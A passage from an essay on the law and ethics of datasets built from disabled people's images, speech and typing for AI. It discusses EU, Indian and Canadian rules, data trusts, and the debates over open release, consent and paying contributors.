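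This allowance does not cover sharing a dataset as a public benchmark, because it bans other parties from accessing the data and requires the data to be deleted. A steward who wants to publish still needs another legal basis, normally explicit consent. A company that relies on the allowance would have to gather its own data, test its model and then delete the data, and the next company would have to start again. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended limiting the allowance by keeping the "strictly necessary" test and clearly defining the scope, the National Law Review reported. Such limits protect individuals, but they may mean that the same small communities get more requests for data. The regulation does not require anyone to look for bias.

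The GDPR may also change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the proposal would write into law that organisations may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already claim this basis, but its legality is disputed. The privacy group noyb called the plan "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026). The Council would keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the GDPR would still cover folders labelled with a code wherever someone can be re-identified.

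None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Under the current GDPR, a legitimate interest is not enough to permit the use of health data, because one of the special exceptions must also apply. The proposal would therefore matter most for images whose owners' disability is not apparent, and for bystanders.

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, while the ORBIT-India contributors were filming, but its main duties did not yet apply. Under the act, consent must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. The act has no stricter category for health or disability data. Research is exempt from much of the act if it meets government standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person.

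The act's only rule specifically about disability is that if a disabled person has a lawful guardian, the guardian must give consent. The same section requires parents to consent for children. This may protect someone who cannot understand what a dataset is, but it also gives no formal say to an adult who could understand a simple explanation, and a guardian could agree to publication against the person's wishes. A careful steward would ask both the guardian and the disabled person.

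### Standards and community control

Laws set minimum conditions but give stewards no guidance on how to treat contributors well. In 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published CAN-ASC-6.2, a standard on accessible and equitable AI. Under the standard, organisations should involve disabled people throughout the life of an AI system and make sure that they benefit equally without suffering greater harm. The standard is voluntary unless the government writes it into regulations. It offers stewards a useful principle, but they must still use their own judgement to choose between an open licence and controlled access.

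Kamikubo and colleagues (2022) recommend that contributors help decide how stewards collect, maintain, share and interpret the data, and that researchers pay contributors properly and stay in contact with them after a project ends. The 2021 review by Kamikubo and colleagues stresses the need for a standard way of documenting datasets, but none of the 190 datasets in the 2022 study had explicitly adopted one. With a common form, a developer could learn before downloading a dataset what its contributors had agreed to.

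Disability organisations have mostly acted case by case. The National Federation of the Blind endorsed the principles Be My Eyes set for itself, while the three groups that worked with Choksi and colleagues wrote their own conditions of use. Some projects go further and put members of the community in charge of the research. Tang and colleagues, whose senior author stutters, have recorded 51 English speakers who stutter and worked with people who stutter to develop the rules for labelling stuttered speech.

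A data trust would make such control permanent. Contributors would transfer their data, or their rights over it, to trustees with a legal duty to act in their interests. A company that wanted the images would apply to the trustees, who could refuse, charge a fee or attach conditions, and could sue if the company broke those conditions. The trustees could also approve a use that nobody had foreseen when the contributors signed, without having to trace every contributor.

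Neither VizWiz nor the ORBIT datasets have a data trust. A trust needs money for lawyers and secure storage, which is hard to justify for a collection as small as 12 people's videos of their belongings. One trust could hold many small collections, but its trustees would then have to represent people with very different disabilities and views. The trust would also have to be set up before the data goes public, since trustees cannot control copies that others already hold under an open licence.

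### Where people still disagree

The dispute between open and controlled access is partly about who would be excluded. Supporters of open release point to students, start-ups and disabled developers who would never get through an application process. Opponents point out that a company could also use the open data to build a tool that screens out disabled applicants. There is little evidence on how many useful products exist only because a dataset was open. Until there is more, the sensitivity of the images seems a better guide than a general preference for openness. By that standard, open release is reasonable for most photos of household objects but hard to defend for signing videos, because the face has to stay visible.

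An opt-out includes more people but treats silence as agreement, as the Be My Eyes case showed. The "legitimate interest" proposal in Europe would move the law towards opt-outs, because people could object to the use of their data but nobody would have to ask them first. The case for asking first is stronger when data reveals a disability, because a mistake is harder to undo and a disability-first project depends on the trust of a community it will probably need again.

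Individual consent is the usual standard in research ethics, so anyone proposing an alternative has to justify letting a committee decide about someone else's photo. The best argument for community consent is that some harms fall on people outside the dataset. A person with Parkinson's disease may be willing to share their typing data, but a detector built from it would affect everyone who types in a similar way. A community organisation can weigh that risk, and it has more power than one contributor to enforce conditions against a company. However, it may be wrong about what its members want, or represent only the most active of them. Community approval therefore works better as an addition to individual consent than as a replacement for it.

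The last dispute is about paying contributors. Tang and colleagues list fair pay among the questions that disability-first projects have yet to settle. Payment can push people who need money into revealing more than they want to, as some of Park and colleagues' participants warned, but ORBIT's contributors objected when the team offered to pay a charity instead of them. A flat hourly wage for filming would partly meet both concerns, provided that contributors still receive it if they later refuse publication. A share of later profits is much harder to arrange, because it requires a steward who knows which companies use the data and can charge them. Releasing the data under an open licence that permits commercial use rules this out.
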